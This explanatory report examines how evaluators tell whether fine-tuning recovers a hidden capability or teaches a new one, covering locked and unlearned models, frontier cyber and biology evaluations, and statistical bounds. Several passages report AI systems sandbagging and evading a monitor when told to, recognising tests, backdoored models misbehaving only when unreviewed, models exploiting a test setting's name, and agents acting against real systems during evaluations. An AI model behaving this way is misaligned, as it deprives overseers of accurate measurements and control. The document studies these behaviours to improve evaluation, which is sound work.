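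The most reliable way to keep knowledge out of a model is to filter it out of the training data. In Shilov and colleagues' small models, biology took seven times as many steps to relearn after strict filtering as after RMU. *Deep Ignorance* tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, whereas 16 steps or fewer undid most of the unlearning methods in Che and colleagues' study. Rapid relearning is therefore a sign that a particular method suppressed the knowledge, and is not inevitable in language models. However, *Deep Ignorance* also found that a filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt.

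## Telling recovered capabilities from newly taught ones

When fine-tuning raises a model's score, the model may already have had the skill, or the training may have taught it. Researchers call the first case *elicitation* and the second *teaching*. To tell them apart in an unfamiliar model, an evaluator has to look at how the improvement came about. The evaluator can measure how much training data and how many trained parameters were used, how fast the model learned compared with one that lacks the skill, and how the training affected performance on items absent from the training data.

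### Why the score cannot decide

Suppose two models get 25% on a four-option biology test, and both get 80% after fine-tuning. The first already knew the answers but was locked so that it didn't give them, while the second knew no biology until it learned some from the fine-tuning examples. We can't tell the two models apart from these scores alone.

The training method also doesn't settle whether a capability was recovered or newly taught. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) rejects the idea that reinforcement learning only brings out existing skills, since the model learns from its own attempts, and that imitating good answers teaches new ones. Imitation can teach behaviour the model would never have produced by itself, but only if the examples are good enough. Reinforcement learning may only amplify what the model already does if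 the training keeps it close to its original state. The distinction depends on whether training makes reachable behaviours more likely or extends the set of behaviours the model can reach.

Some cases are partly recovery and partly teaching. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learned to match medical terms with their catalogue codes. It learned a pair sooner if it already had a weak association between the term and the code. In such cases, fine-tuning strengthens an association that was too weak to produce the right answer.

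### Speed and transfer

A hidden skill should return faster than a missing one can be learned. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, tested this with small models that write children's stories. They trained six models to stop writing stories with a twist, then trained them to write twists again. The control model had seen no stories with twists in its original training. Two of the six started at the same level as the control, which makes them the fairest comparison:

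| Steps of retraining | Suppressed model A | Suppressed model B | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, so an evaluator who looked only at the end of training would have seen no difference. The early differences are also less certain than they look, because nearly all of the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from 16 stories. If so, 44% and 31% differ by only two stories. The loss is stronger evidence, because in the suppressed models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

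In practice, it is hard to find a control that matches the suspected model in everything except the skill. The unlearning experiments used models trained on filtered data, but an outside auditor rarely has such a model. A different model of similar size is a poor substitute because it may learn everything faster or slower. Slow learning is also weak evidence that a skill is absent, since fine-tuning barely recovered the hidden skill in some models locked with circuit-breaking.

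Transfer to new items is often easier to test, as in the experiments where unlearned models that relearned some facts also recovered unrelated ones. Such tests work less well for procedures, because examples of long multiplication teach a rule that applies to any multiplication problem, and a model learning that rule for the first time would also do well on new problems. For a procedure, transfer suggests recovery only when it goes beyond what the examples could have taught, as when a single program unlocked a model's general ability to write code.

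### How few parameters are enough

Evaluators can also limit how many parameters training changes. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025) trained randomly chosen parameters and froze the rest. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. The share of the gap closed followed an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained parameters increased. This pattern held across model sizes and families, including reasoning models, and across several task formats and domains.

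Tens of thousands of parameters is still a tiny fraction of a model with 8 billion, where 10,000 is about one in 800,000. However, the baseline for the gap was a model with no fine-tuning, and such models often fail to answer in the required form. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning how to present an answer.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained even fewer. They took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, froze its weights, and learned a correction for each weight matrix W:

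W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W, and the Ps are fixed random matrices. Only the numbers v₁ to v_u change in training, and many weight matrices can share them. Training 13 such numbers with reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 76% to 91%.

The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, about as much as 26 letters of plain text. An update this small seems too small to contain a method for solving word problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, for example by making its solutions longer.

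The size of the gain is doubtful, though. They also report a score of 88.2% on GSM8K for the same model without training, a figure taken from another study. Much of the rise from 76% may therefore reflect the prompt or the expected answer format. The results on harder problems are more persuasive. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the average was 40.3% without training, 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and 55.2% with full fine-tuning, so training 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. The 40.3% and 55.2% averages also come from the other study.

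The number of parameters needed depends on the training method and the model family. When Morris and colleagues trained the same 13 parameters by imitation, the model reached only 83% on GSM8K. They argue that imitation makes a model fit every detail of the example solutions, including wording irrelevant to correctness, whereas a reward for correct answers carries little information but nearly all of it is relevant. An evaluator who used imitation might therefore judge a skill new when reinforcement learning would have shown that it was latent. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama models, possibly because Qwen's original training included similar problems.

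### Excess description length

The number of trained parameters limits how much a model can learn from the training data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate how many bits the model actually learned.

The measure starts from the model's loss on each answer, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct one. If the model considers four options equally likely, the correct answer costs 2 bits. If it gives the correct answer a probability of one half, the cost is 1 bit, and if it is certain and right, the cost is zero. The excess description length, or EDL, of training on n examples is

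EDL = [ℓ(θ₀; x₁, y₁) + ℓ(θ₁; x₂, y₂) + … + ℓ(θₙ₋₁; xₙ, yₙ)] − n·L_test(θ*)

Here θᵢ₋₁ is the model just before it trains on question xᵢ with answer yᵢ, so the sum in brackets is the total loss on the answers, each measured before the model trains on it. L_test(θ*) is the average loss on the answer to a new question after training ends.

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them one by one, using the model's predictions to compress each message, and after each answer both train their copies on it. The bracketed sum is the total number of bits Alice sends. The last term is the number of bits she would need to send n new answers using the finished model. The difference is the number of bits in her message that went into improving the model's predictions.

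Memorising the training answers does not count towards the EDL. If the answers are random, the trained model predicts new ones no better than it did before training, and the EDL is about zero however long training lasts.

### A worked example

A test might draw on 100 unrelated facts, with four options per question. Two models start by guessing, so their loss is 2 bits per question.

The first model already contains all 100 facts but has a lock that one example opens. Encoding the first answer takes 2 bits, and encoding each later answer takes none. The trained model makes no mistakes on new questions, so the EDL is 2 bits whether training uses 10 examples or 1,000.

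The second model starts without any of the facts and needs one example of each to learn it. Suppose it trains on 100 randomly drawn questions. Because of repeats, these cover only about 63 different facts, and encoding them at 2 bits each takes about 127 bits. The model is still at chance on the other 37 facts, so encoding a new answer takes 0.73 bits on average, or 73 bits for 100 answers. The EDL is 127 − 73 = 54 bits.

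| Training examples | Locked model: EDL | Locked model: EDL per example | Ignorant model: cost of a new answer | Ignorant model: EDL | Ignorant model: EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 bits | 0.20 | 1.81 bits | 1 bit | 0.10 |
| 100 | 2 bits | 0.02 | 0.73 bits | 54 bits | 0.54 |
| 200 | 2 bits | 0.01 | 0.27 bits | 120 bits | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 2 bits | 0.002 | 0.00 bits | 200 bits | 0.20 |

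After 1,000 examples both models answer perfectly, but one has absorbed 2 bits and the other 200. In elicitation, the EDL per example falls from the start because further examples add nothing. In teaching, it rises at first, because the model has to cover much of the subject before it does well on new questions, and falls only once most examples repeat what the model knows. Donoway and colleagues derive this rise and fall from a toy model of the same kind, and expect it whenever a skill has many parts to learn.

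A low EDL alone doesn't show that a capability was hidden. After 10 examples, the ignorant model has the lower EDL because it has hardly learned anything, so the evaluator has to compare EDL with how much the model improved. But if the test drew on one fact instead of 100, both models would have an EDL of 2 bits and learn equally fast. A simple new skill can therefore look exactly like a hidden one, which is another reason to use a control model.

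Donoway and colleagues also argue that a single yes-or-no answer can give a model many bits of information about which rule to follow. This is possible when the model thought that answer very unlikely. However, a yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit when averaged over the possible answers.

### Does the measure work on real models?

*Bits That Count* reports experiments on several model families, with tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting an existing capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level of performance. Sometimes a few bits from one example were enough to elicit much of a model's best performance.

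The most convincing test changes what a model knows beforehand. In experiments that Donoway and colleagues summarise, a model first learned a skill such as multiplication in one form and then trained on the target task. This preparation reduced the information the task required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the EDL changed from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern. Because the researchers had added the skill themselves, the change must come from prior knowledge rather than another difference between tasks.

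EDL per example can still mislead an evaluator. It can fall early even when the skill is new, because models learn the format of an answer quickly. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the loss only on the answer, without the surrounding text. EDL also depends on training settings such as the learning rate, so two measurements are comparable only if the settings match. So far the theory covers only supervised fine-tuning.

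Neither work tests a model that deliberately hides a skill. If a lock resists fine-tuning, a hidden skill could require a lot of training to recover, and its EDL might then resemble that of a newly taught skill.

### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, based an auditing method on the number of trained parameters. They studied behavioural tendencies, such as flattering the user, rather than dangerous skills. All their models could produce the behaviours, and they asked whether a model already tended to do so in circumstances the auditor had not thought of.

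For the larger models, the method works as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour.
2. Attach a LoRA adapter to the model, choose a random fraction p of its parameters, and train only those for a fixed number of steps, such as 100.
3. Have another language model score how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts.
4. Divide this score by the score after training the whole adapter.
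5. Repeat the procedure with control models, or with behaviours the model is not believed to have.

Kane and colleagues' main test on an ordinary public model used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made this model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter's parameters, training on false claims about code reached 0.64 of the full-training score. The two control behaviours, lashing out and recommending hard drugs, stayed at 0.00.

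This contrast may exaggerate how well the method detects hidden tendencies. Developers train models not to abuse users or recommend drugs, so these behaviours may be unusually hard to instil with a small update. A test on Gemma3-27b-it used more neutral controls, such as answering in Greek or mentioning birds in almost every sentence. These required training at least 25% of the parameters. Gemma already tends to express distress in long conversations, and training 5% of the parameters brought this out about as strongly as training all of them.

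The method also worked on models with deliberately installed behaviours. Kane and colleagues trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten kinds of prompt attack failed to distinguish these models from well-behaved controls, but training 5% of the parameters told all five apart from their controls. Without a control, comparing behaviours within each model identified the hidden one in four of the five models, but failed on the one that left tasks unfinished.

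Training too many or too few parameters makes the difference between the model and the controls disappear. If all parameters are trained, the controls learn the behaviour too, and if only a very small fraction are trained, no model learns anything. The useful range was usually between 3 and 25%, but it varied between experiments, even for the same model. When Kane and colleagues compared Gemma with other models instead of comparing different behaviours, they had to train 15 to 25% of its parameters before it showed its full distress. An auditor who tries many fractions and reports the one with the largest difference could easily find a difference by chance. Kane and colleagues do not give rates of false alarms or missed behaviours.

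We don't know whether the method would reveal a hidden skill in virology. It would at least require good examples of the skill, which are much harder to obtain than examples of a model being rude.

### A small edit is not a small storage site

These results do not show that a capability is stored in very few components. Even if training 100 parameters restores half of a skill, the skill may not be stored in those parameters.

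*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trains randomly chosen parameters and freezes the rest. Two random sets of 100 parameters from an 8-billion-parameter model have less than one chance in 100,000 of sharing a parameter. If either set is enough to bring out a skill, the skill can hardly be stored in both. It must depend on the frozen parameters, and the trained ones only change whether or how the model uses it. A password is the extreme case, because it restores a skill without changing any parameters.

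Changing a few numbers can have wide effects. Changing one weight in an early layer alters the input to every later layer. In the method of Morris and colleagues, a single trained number can adjust weight matrices in every layer at once. That edit contains little information, but it is not confined to a small part of the network.

Wang and Veitch (2025) conclude in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour, even when the location is chosen carefully. They looked for the best possible edit to a model's activations at a given location. In one case, the evidence for a particular location appeared strong, yet the best edits at random locations could change the behaviour as effectively as training the whole model. This goes further than *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, which found that the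 locations researchers identify are often not the best places to edit.

If ablating five attention heads destroys a skill and ablating five random heads does not, the model needs something in the first five for that skill. By contrast, restoring a skill by training five random heads would show only that those heads can influence it.

Sometimes the suppression of a capability is concentrated in a few components. In a small model that counted letters, Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning had left the old counting ability mostly intact and added a thin "wrapper" over it. Removing the 5 to 15 neurons that held the wrapper restored the old ability. The experiment doesn't show how widely the counting ability itself was spread.

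### When the distinction matters

The origin of a skill hardly matters to someone who has a model's weights and wants to misuse it. They can fine-tune every parameter, and a model that has just been taught to design a pathogen is as useful to them as one that already could. But they do care how hard the skill is to obtain. Recovering a hidden skill may take only a few examples, while teaching a new one may take a large collection of specialised material they lack. Donoway and colleagues note that this difference matters for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. If two models reach the same performance with the same computing power, the one that needs a large dataset presents a higher barrier to misuse.

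The distinction matters much more for a claim about what a model can do without further training. Suppose a company offers a model only through its website and doesn't let users fine-tune it. If an evaluator's training taught the model the skill, the high score is no evidence of what users could get from the model, and treating the skill as a hidden capability could lead to needless restrictions. If the training recovered a skill the model already had, a user might reach it with the right prompt. Readers can't tell which happened if the evaluator reports only that the score rose from 30% to 70%. A rise after 20 examples suggests a hidden capability if a comparable model without the skill did not improve, whereas a rise that took 200,000 examples could easily be the result of teaching.

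## Elicitation in evaluations of real frontier models

People who evaluate a commercial model see only its scores and have to judge how much better elicitation would raise them, whereas researchers who lock a model themselves know what it is hiding. In recent evaluations, better elicitation sometimes raised scores a lot, but the gaps had ordinary explanations, such as too little time, too few attempts or a model that refused to answer. None of these gaps shows that a dangerous capability was hidden in a few components. But the evaluations could easily have missed such a case, because they mostly examine what a model writes and does, and rarely what happens inside it.

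### Tools, time and repeated attempts

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) gives the best-known early estimate of the elicitation gap. It surveys techniques such as better prompting, tool use and picking the best of several answers. Most of these improved benchmark scores at least as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and for some the equivalent increase was more than twentyfold. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because current models have learned to use tools and reason at length.

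More recently, the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in sandboxes without public internet access. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

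OpenAI's own experts got a different result. They gave Astra web access, its highest reasoning setting and up to 64 subagents, which are additional copies of a model that work on parts of a task. The experts supervised the runs for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into a working attack. That version turned out to lack some of the usual protections, so the experts asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra broke into the hardened kernel of an operating system within 12 hours.

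The difference matters for OpenAI's decision about safeguards. A model reaches the company's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. An evaluator who had seen only Irregular's results might well have placed Astra below that level. But the two teams attacked different targets, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from elicitation.

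The number of attempts also affects how capable a model appears. Astra's average success rate on ten long hacking scenarios was 59%, so a tester who ran each scenario once would expect about six successes. But Astra solved nine of the ten at least once, which is the more relevant figure for an attacker who can keep trying until something works.

Grading can hide skill too. OpenAI found that the public grading software for SEC-bench Pro could not reliably trace a flaw to its cause, which limited the score any model could reach, so the company replaced that part of the grading with another AI agent. Scores can also be too high. On ExploitBench, which asks for attacks based on known flaws, Astra got full marks even though in one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one it remembered.

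### The Zero Energy cyber range

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. The UK AI Security Institute's earlier ranges contained a weak route for models to find. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no planted route. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

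| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

These results depend heavily on how long the models were allowed to work. If the Institute had stopped every run after 24 hours, at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes would have counted as failures. For the same reason, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weak evidence that it lacks the skill. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports the Institute's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

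The AI Security Institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This makes sense for a test of what the models can do, but the Institute warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. The model version also matters. According to Thesis9's description of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI has a version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests and reserves it for a smaller group of approved security users.

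Other conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Nobody was monitoring the network and responding to intruders. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the Institute had intended, although they had no login details. The successes are therefore better evidence of what the models can do once they have a foothold than of whether they could get in from outside. The Institute plans to test the two starting points separately.

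The lack of internet access probably made the task harder. The AI Security Institute used to allow it in some cyber evaluations because real attackers have it. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents in a small number of runs used that access to act against real people and systems. The Institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and tightened the controls before resuming most of its work. OpenAI also keeps ExploitGym, another hacking benchmark, offline, partly to make it harder for a model to break out of the test.

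More realistic tools make a test better at eliciting a dangerous skill, but they also let the model do more harm during the test. This trade-off did not matter much when models were weaker. The Institute calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' overall ability, but because the models had extra access, the result is not a floor for attacks that start from outside a network.

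### Refusals and helpful-only versions

Refusals are the only kind of suppression that developers routinely measure. OpenAI reports two scores for each of its four tests for the High level in biology, the actual score and the score with every refusal counted as correct. The second is an upper bound on how well Astra would do if it answered every question.

| Test | As scored | Refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's mark |
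|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Practical laboratory know-how | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The adjustment changes the outcome only for practical know-how. Counting every refusal as correct gives an upper bound, because the model would presumably get some of those questions wrong. If refusals originally earned no credit, Astra refused 16 of the 60 questions and answered 38 of the other 44 correctly, or 86%. It would still exceed the mark if it did as well on the refused questions. On published protocols, the score is below the mark even with every refusal counted as correct, so refusals can't explain the low score.

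For the Critical level, OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version. The scores on three new tests were:

| What the model predicts | Astra | Helpful-only version | OpenAI's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| How mutations change a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

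The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on the other, and remained well short of all three marks. So refusals were not the reason Astra stayed below the Critical level on these tests.

Anthropic used the same approach to test whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. The ordinary version refused, and the helpful-only version performed well below the level needed to run one autonomously. Anthropic also tested a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 on influence campaigns.

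Testing a helpful-only version reveals only the capabilities that refusal training suppresses. A lock that came from an earlier stage of training, or that a developer installed on purpose, might well be in the helpful-only version too. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging audit, training the locked models to comply with harmful requests stopped the refusals but did not improve their scores.

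A low score can be hard to explain even when the model doesn't refuse, as one of OpenAI's older biology tests shows. The model saw five candidate proteins and had to identify which would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but the prompt didn't say so. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, while both Astra and its helpful-only version scored 0.0%. If a correct answer meant naming only the right protein, a model that picked one at random would score 20%.

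Astra may have scored zero because it named several proteins each time, or none, although a zero from a stronger model looks suspicious. OpenAI also found that some unfinished versions of the model had inferred the number of correct answers from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". A model that didn't use this clue would score lower even if its biology knowledge were just as good. OpenAI has retired the test, partly for this reason.

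### Fine-tuning for the dangerous task

The experiments on locked and unlearned models suggest that testers should fine-tune a model on the dangerous task itself. This does not seem to be standard in OpenAI's tests of Astra. The company names two elicitation methods, prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps).

Some of the biology tests gave Astra a lot of help in other ways. In one, Astra had to predict how well altered viral shells would package, and it received 5,000 examples with measured results, a programming environment and web search. Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.529, even though Astra is much stronger in other areas. The scores may have been so close because both models used the examples to build similar prediction software, which would make the score depend more on the data than on either model's knowledge of biology.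 If so, fine-tuning on the same task might add little.

OpenAI went further before it released the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, trying to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained the model to solve capture-the-flag exercises in an environment where it could write and run code.

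The resulting models still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High level in both fields. gpt-oss may have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

This method is much better suited than prompting to finding a hidden capability. It trains the model on the hazardous subject, so it could remove a narrow lock that survives training on harmless tasks. For a model with public weights, it also matters little whether the training recovers a skill or adds one.

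The method could still fail against a circuit-broken lock, or if the model never succeeds at first. The result also applies only to 2025 training methods, but the weights will remain available to people with better ones.

Worst-case fine-tuning is less directly relevant to a model that stays on a company's servers, since most users cannot retrain it so freely. It would still give a rough upper limit on what undiscovered prompts might extract, as in Che and colleagues' experiments, and show what a thief could do with stolen weights.

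### Checks for deliberate underperformance

OpenAI tested whether it would notice if Astra underperformed on purpose, which is called sandbagging. It told Astra to do badly on 400 WMDP questions, each asked three times, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second model, the monitor, read Astra's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging.

When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor flagged fewer than 11% of the answers that Astra got wrong under the instruction but right without it. It flagged nearly 100% of such answers from GPT-5.6 Sol. The same kind of monitor caught none of Astra's underperformance on a set of programming tasks. OpenAI's general monitor, which covers actions as well as reasoning, caught almost none of the WMDP sandbagging by either model, even without an instruction to hide it.

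OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. Multiple-choice tests are especially hard to monitor because a deliberately wrong letter looks like an honest mistake. However, Astra hid its sandbagging only when instructed to. When OpenAI told Astra that its reasoning was being monitored but did not ask it to evade the monitor, detection stayed about the same.

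Written reasoning is also becoming a less dependable source of evidence. The UK AI Security Institute tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write any reasoning, and measured difficulty by how long the problems take people. GPT-5.6 Sol solved problems that take people 3.6 minutes about half the time, and Astra did the same for problems that take 30.9 minutes. The Institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If Astra's figure is roughly right, it could decide to give a wrong answer and work out a plausible one without writing any reasoning for a monitor to read.

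Astra also often recognises tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo therefore judged that the model's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment. The same problem would affect a test of dangerous skills if the model had a reason to hide them. Steering a model to treat a test as real use might help, but it has worked inconsistently in open models.

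The obvious alternative is to look inside the network. OpenAI says it is investigating monitors that use activations, partly because written reasoning has become less informative. It already identifies refusals in its biology tests with "probes", a word that often means simple classifiers trained on activations. A classifier that recognises refusals might not recognise a lock that makes the model give wrong answers.

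The company could go further than outside testers because it has the weights. It could fine-tune Astra on a few correct answers to each hazardous test, add noise to the weights, or look for a direction that separates honest answers from instructed underperformance. The WMDP experiment already provides both kinds of answer. But in Le and colleagues' tests, a direction taken from a model instructed to underperform did not unlock a model that had been locked through training, so a negative result would rule out only some kinds of suppression.

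### What rules and company frameworks require

Rules and industry guidance generally require good elicitation without specifying how good it must be. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, lists proper elicitation as a condition for a valid assessment, along with consistent testing, suitable baselines and careful statistics.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more demanding. It calls for minimising the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model during evaluations, such as sandbagging. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, outlines a company framework based partly on the Code. The outline includes state-of-the-art elicitation, tests at set points during development and deployment, and appropriate safety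 margins.

"State of the art" is a flexible standard, so if most companies rely on prompting, tools and helpful-only versions, a developer could argue that these are enough. Research on locked models suggests that they aren't, at least when there is reason to suspect a hidden skill. A more useful rule would name the methods that testers must try, or require developers to explain why they left out fine-tuning.

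Safety margins are a sensible response to uncertain elicitation, but they are hard to set. Astra's score would have to rise by about 14% on the viral-shell test to reach OpenAI's mark, and by 50% on the protein-mutation test. The 14% margin is enough only if better elicitation could not raise that score by as much. The marks are also uncertain. OpenAI calls them preliminary, and it based the marks for the three newest tests partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

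A company can also act before its tests are conclusive. In August 2026, while it was still testing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. It strengthened its internal controls, and by the model's release in September it had concluded that Astra reached that level. Weak elicitation does less damage when a developer needs convincing evidence of safety before it relaxes its safeguards. But the developer still has to decide when a low score is convincing, and a well-hidden capability would also produce a low score.

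Company rules also change quickly. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework went through four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. The same score may therefore have led to different decisions a year apart, under different elicitation standards.

### Would anyone notice a hidden capability?

A capability hidden by a few components would first appear as a low score, but frontier models get unexpected low scores for many reasons. In SecureBio's results, for example, Astra set a record of 57.8% on one virology test but scored 61.6% on another biology test, below the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6%. Astra's zero on protein binding is even stranger. Testers who treated every such result as a possible sign of a hidden capability would spend most of their time on false alarms.

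Outside testers also have little time and limited access. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning for two of them. The UK AI Security Institute could not complete some of its planned tests of whether Astra's behaviour can be monitored, and during long hacking simulations the Institute was missing up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning. The testers in the Institute's sandbagging audit had far more time and access, but still misjudged three of the five models.

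The developer is in a much better position because it can compare the finished model with versions from earlier in training. A skill that disappears between two versions would be a useful warning. The developer can also fine-tune the model on hazardous tasks and check whether the score rises unusually fast. An honest developer that ran these checks routinely would have a reasonable chance of finding an ordinary lock. Outsiders could not compare the versions themselves, so they would rely on the developer to publish the comparison, which a dishonest developer would have no reason to do.

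Many people can fine-tune an open-weight model, so someone might notice that it learns a hazardous subject suspiciously quickly. But they would need a similar model for comparison, and people who train models for harmful purposes are unlikely to publish their results.

Even a large jump in a score would not show that the suppression was concentrated in a few components. To show that, someone with the weights would have to find those components, switch them off or edit them, and check that the hazardous skill returned while other skills stayed the same. For closed models such as Astra, only the developer or someone it gave the weights to could do this.

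## What a failed elicitation attempt can prove

If a model breaks into a test network, the tester learns that it can break into at least that network. If the model fails, the tester learns less, because the model may lack the skill, the test may be flawed, or something may have suppressed the skill. A failure can still support a safety claim, but only together with assumptions about all three possibilities.

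### Lower and upper bounds

A successful elicitation attempt shows that a model can do at least a certain amount, but justifying a decision to relax safeguards requires an upper bound on what it can do in the conditions where people will use it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish this upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's best performance. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might also learn what it lacks from material in its prompt.

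Small weaknesses in elicitation can add up to a large underestimate. *Frontier Lag* illustrates this with nine features of a test, such as the tools and the reasoning setting. If the choice made for each feature gives 95% of the performance that the best choice would, the test elicits 0.95⁹, or 63%, of the model's full capability. At 90% each, it elicits only 39%. The calculation treats the features as independent, although in practice a strong one can partly make up for a weak one.

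Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues mathematically for the same asymmetry. An evaluator can judge a model only by differences that the evaluator can perceive. A model that can detect finer differences can ignore them and answer as a weaker model would. A model that can't tell two inputs apart must answer both in the same way, so it can't pass for a stronger model once the evaluator tries both. Behaviour can therefore prove that a model can distinguish two inputs, but never that it can't. Mahran concludes that a safety case based on behaviour alone must assume that the model cooperates.

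The proof concerns what is possible in principle, and it assumes the model can work out the weaker model's answers perfectly. It applies to a fixed model. Mahran treats a fine-tuned model as a different one, so the result is compatible with the experiments in which fine-tuning exposed a hidden skill. Those experiments suggest testers can sometimes get an upper bound by changing the model.

### Zero successes in 60 tasks

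Suppose a model attempts 60 independent hacking tasks, drawn at random from a large pool, and solves none. If its true success rate on the pool is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰. That probability falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a rule for choosing the number of samples. To have a probability of at least 1 − η of seeing an event that occurs in a fraction ε of cases, a tester needs m ≥ ln(1/η)/ε samples. With both ε and η at 0.05, m is 60. If all 60 attempts fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 5%.

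The bound is weaker if the tasks are not independent. If the 60 tasks consist of six groups of ten near-copies that a model either solves or fails together, the tester has only six independent results, and the upper bound rises to 39%. A low success rate may still be dangerous. If a model succeeds 4% of the time, an attacker who uses it on 50 comparable targets has an 87% chance of at least one success.

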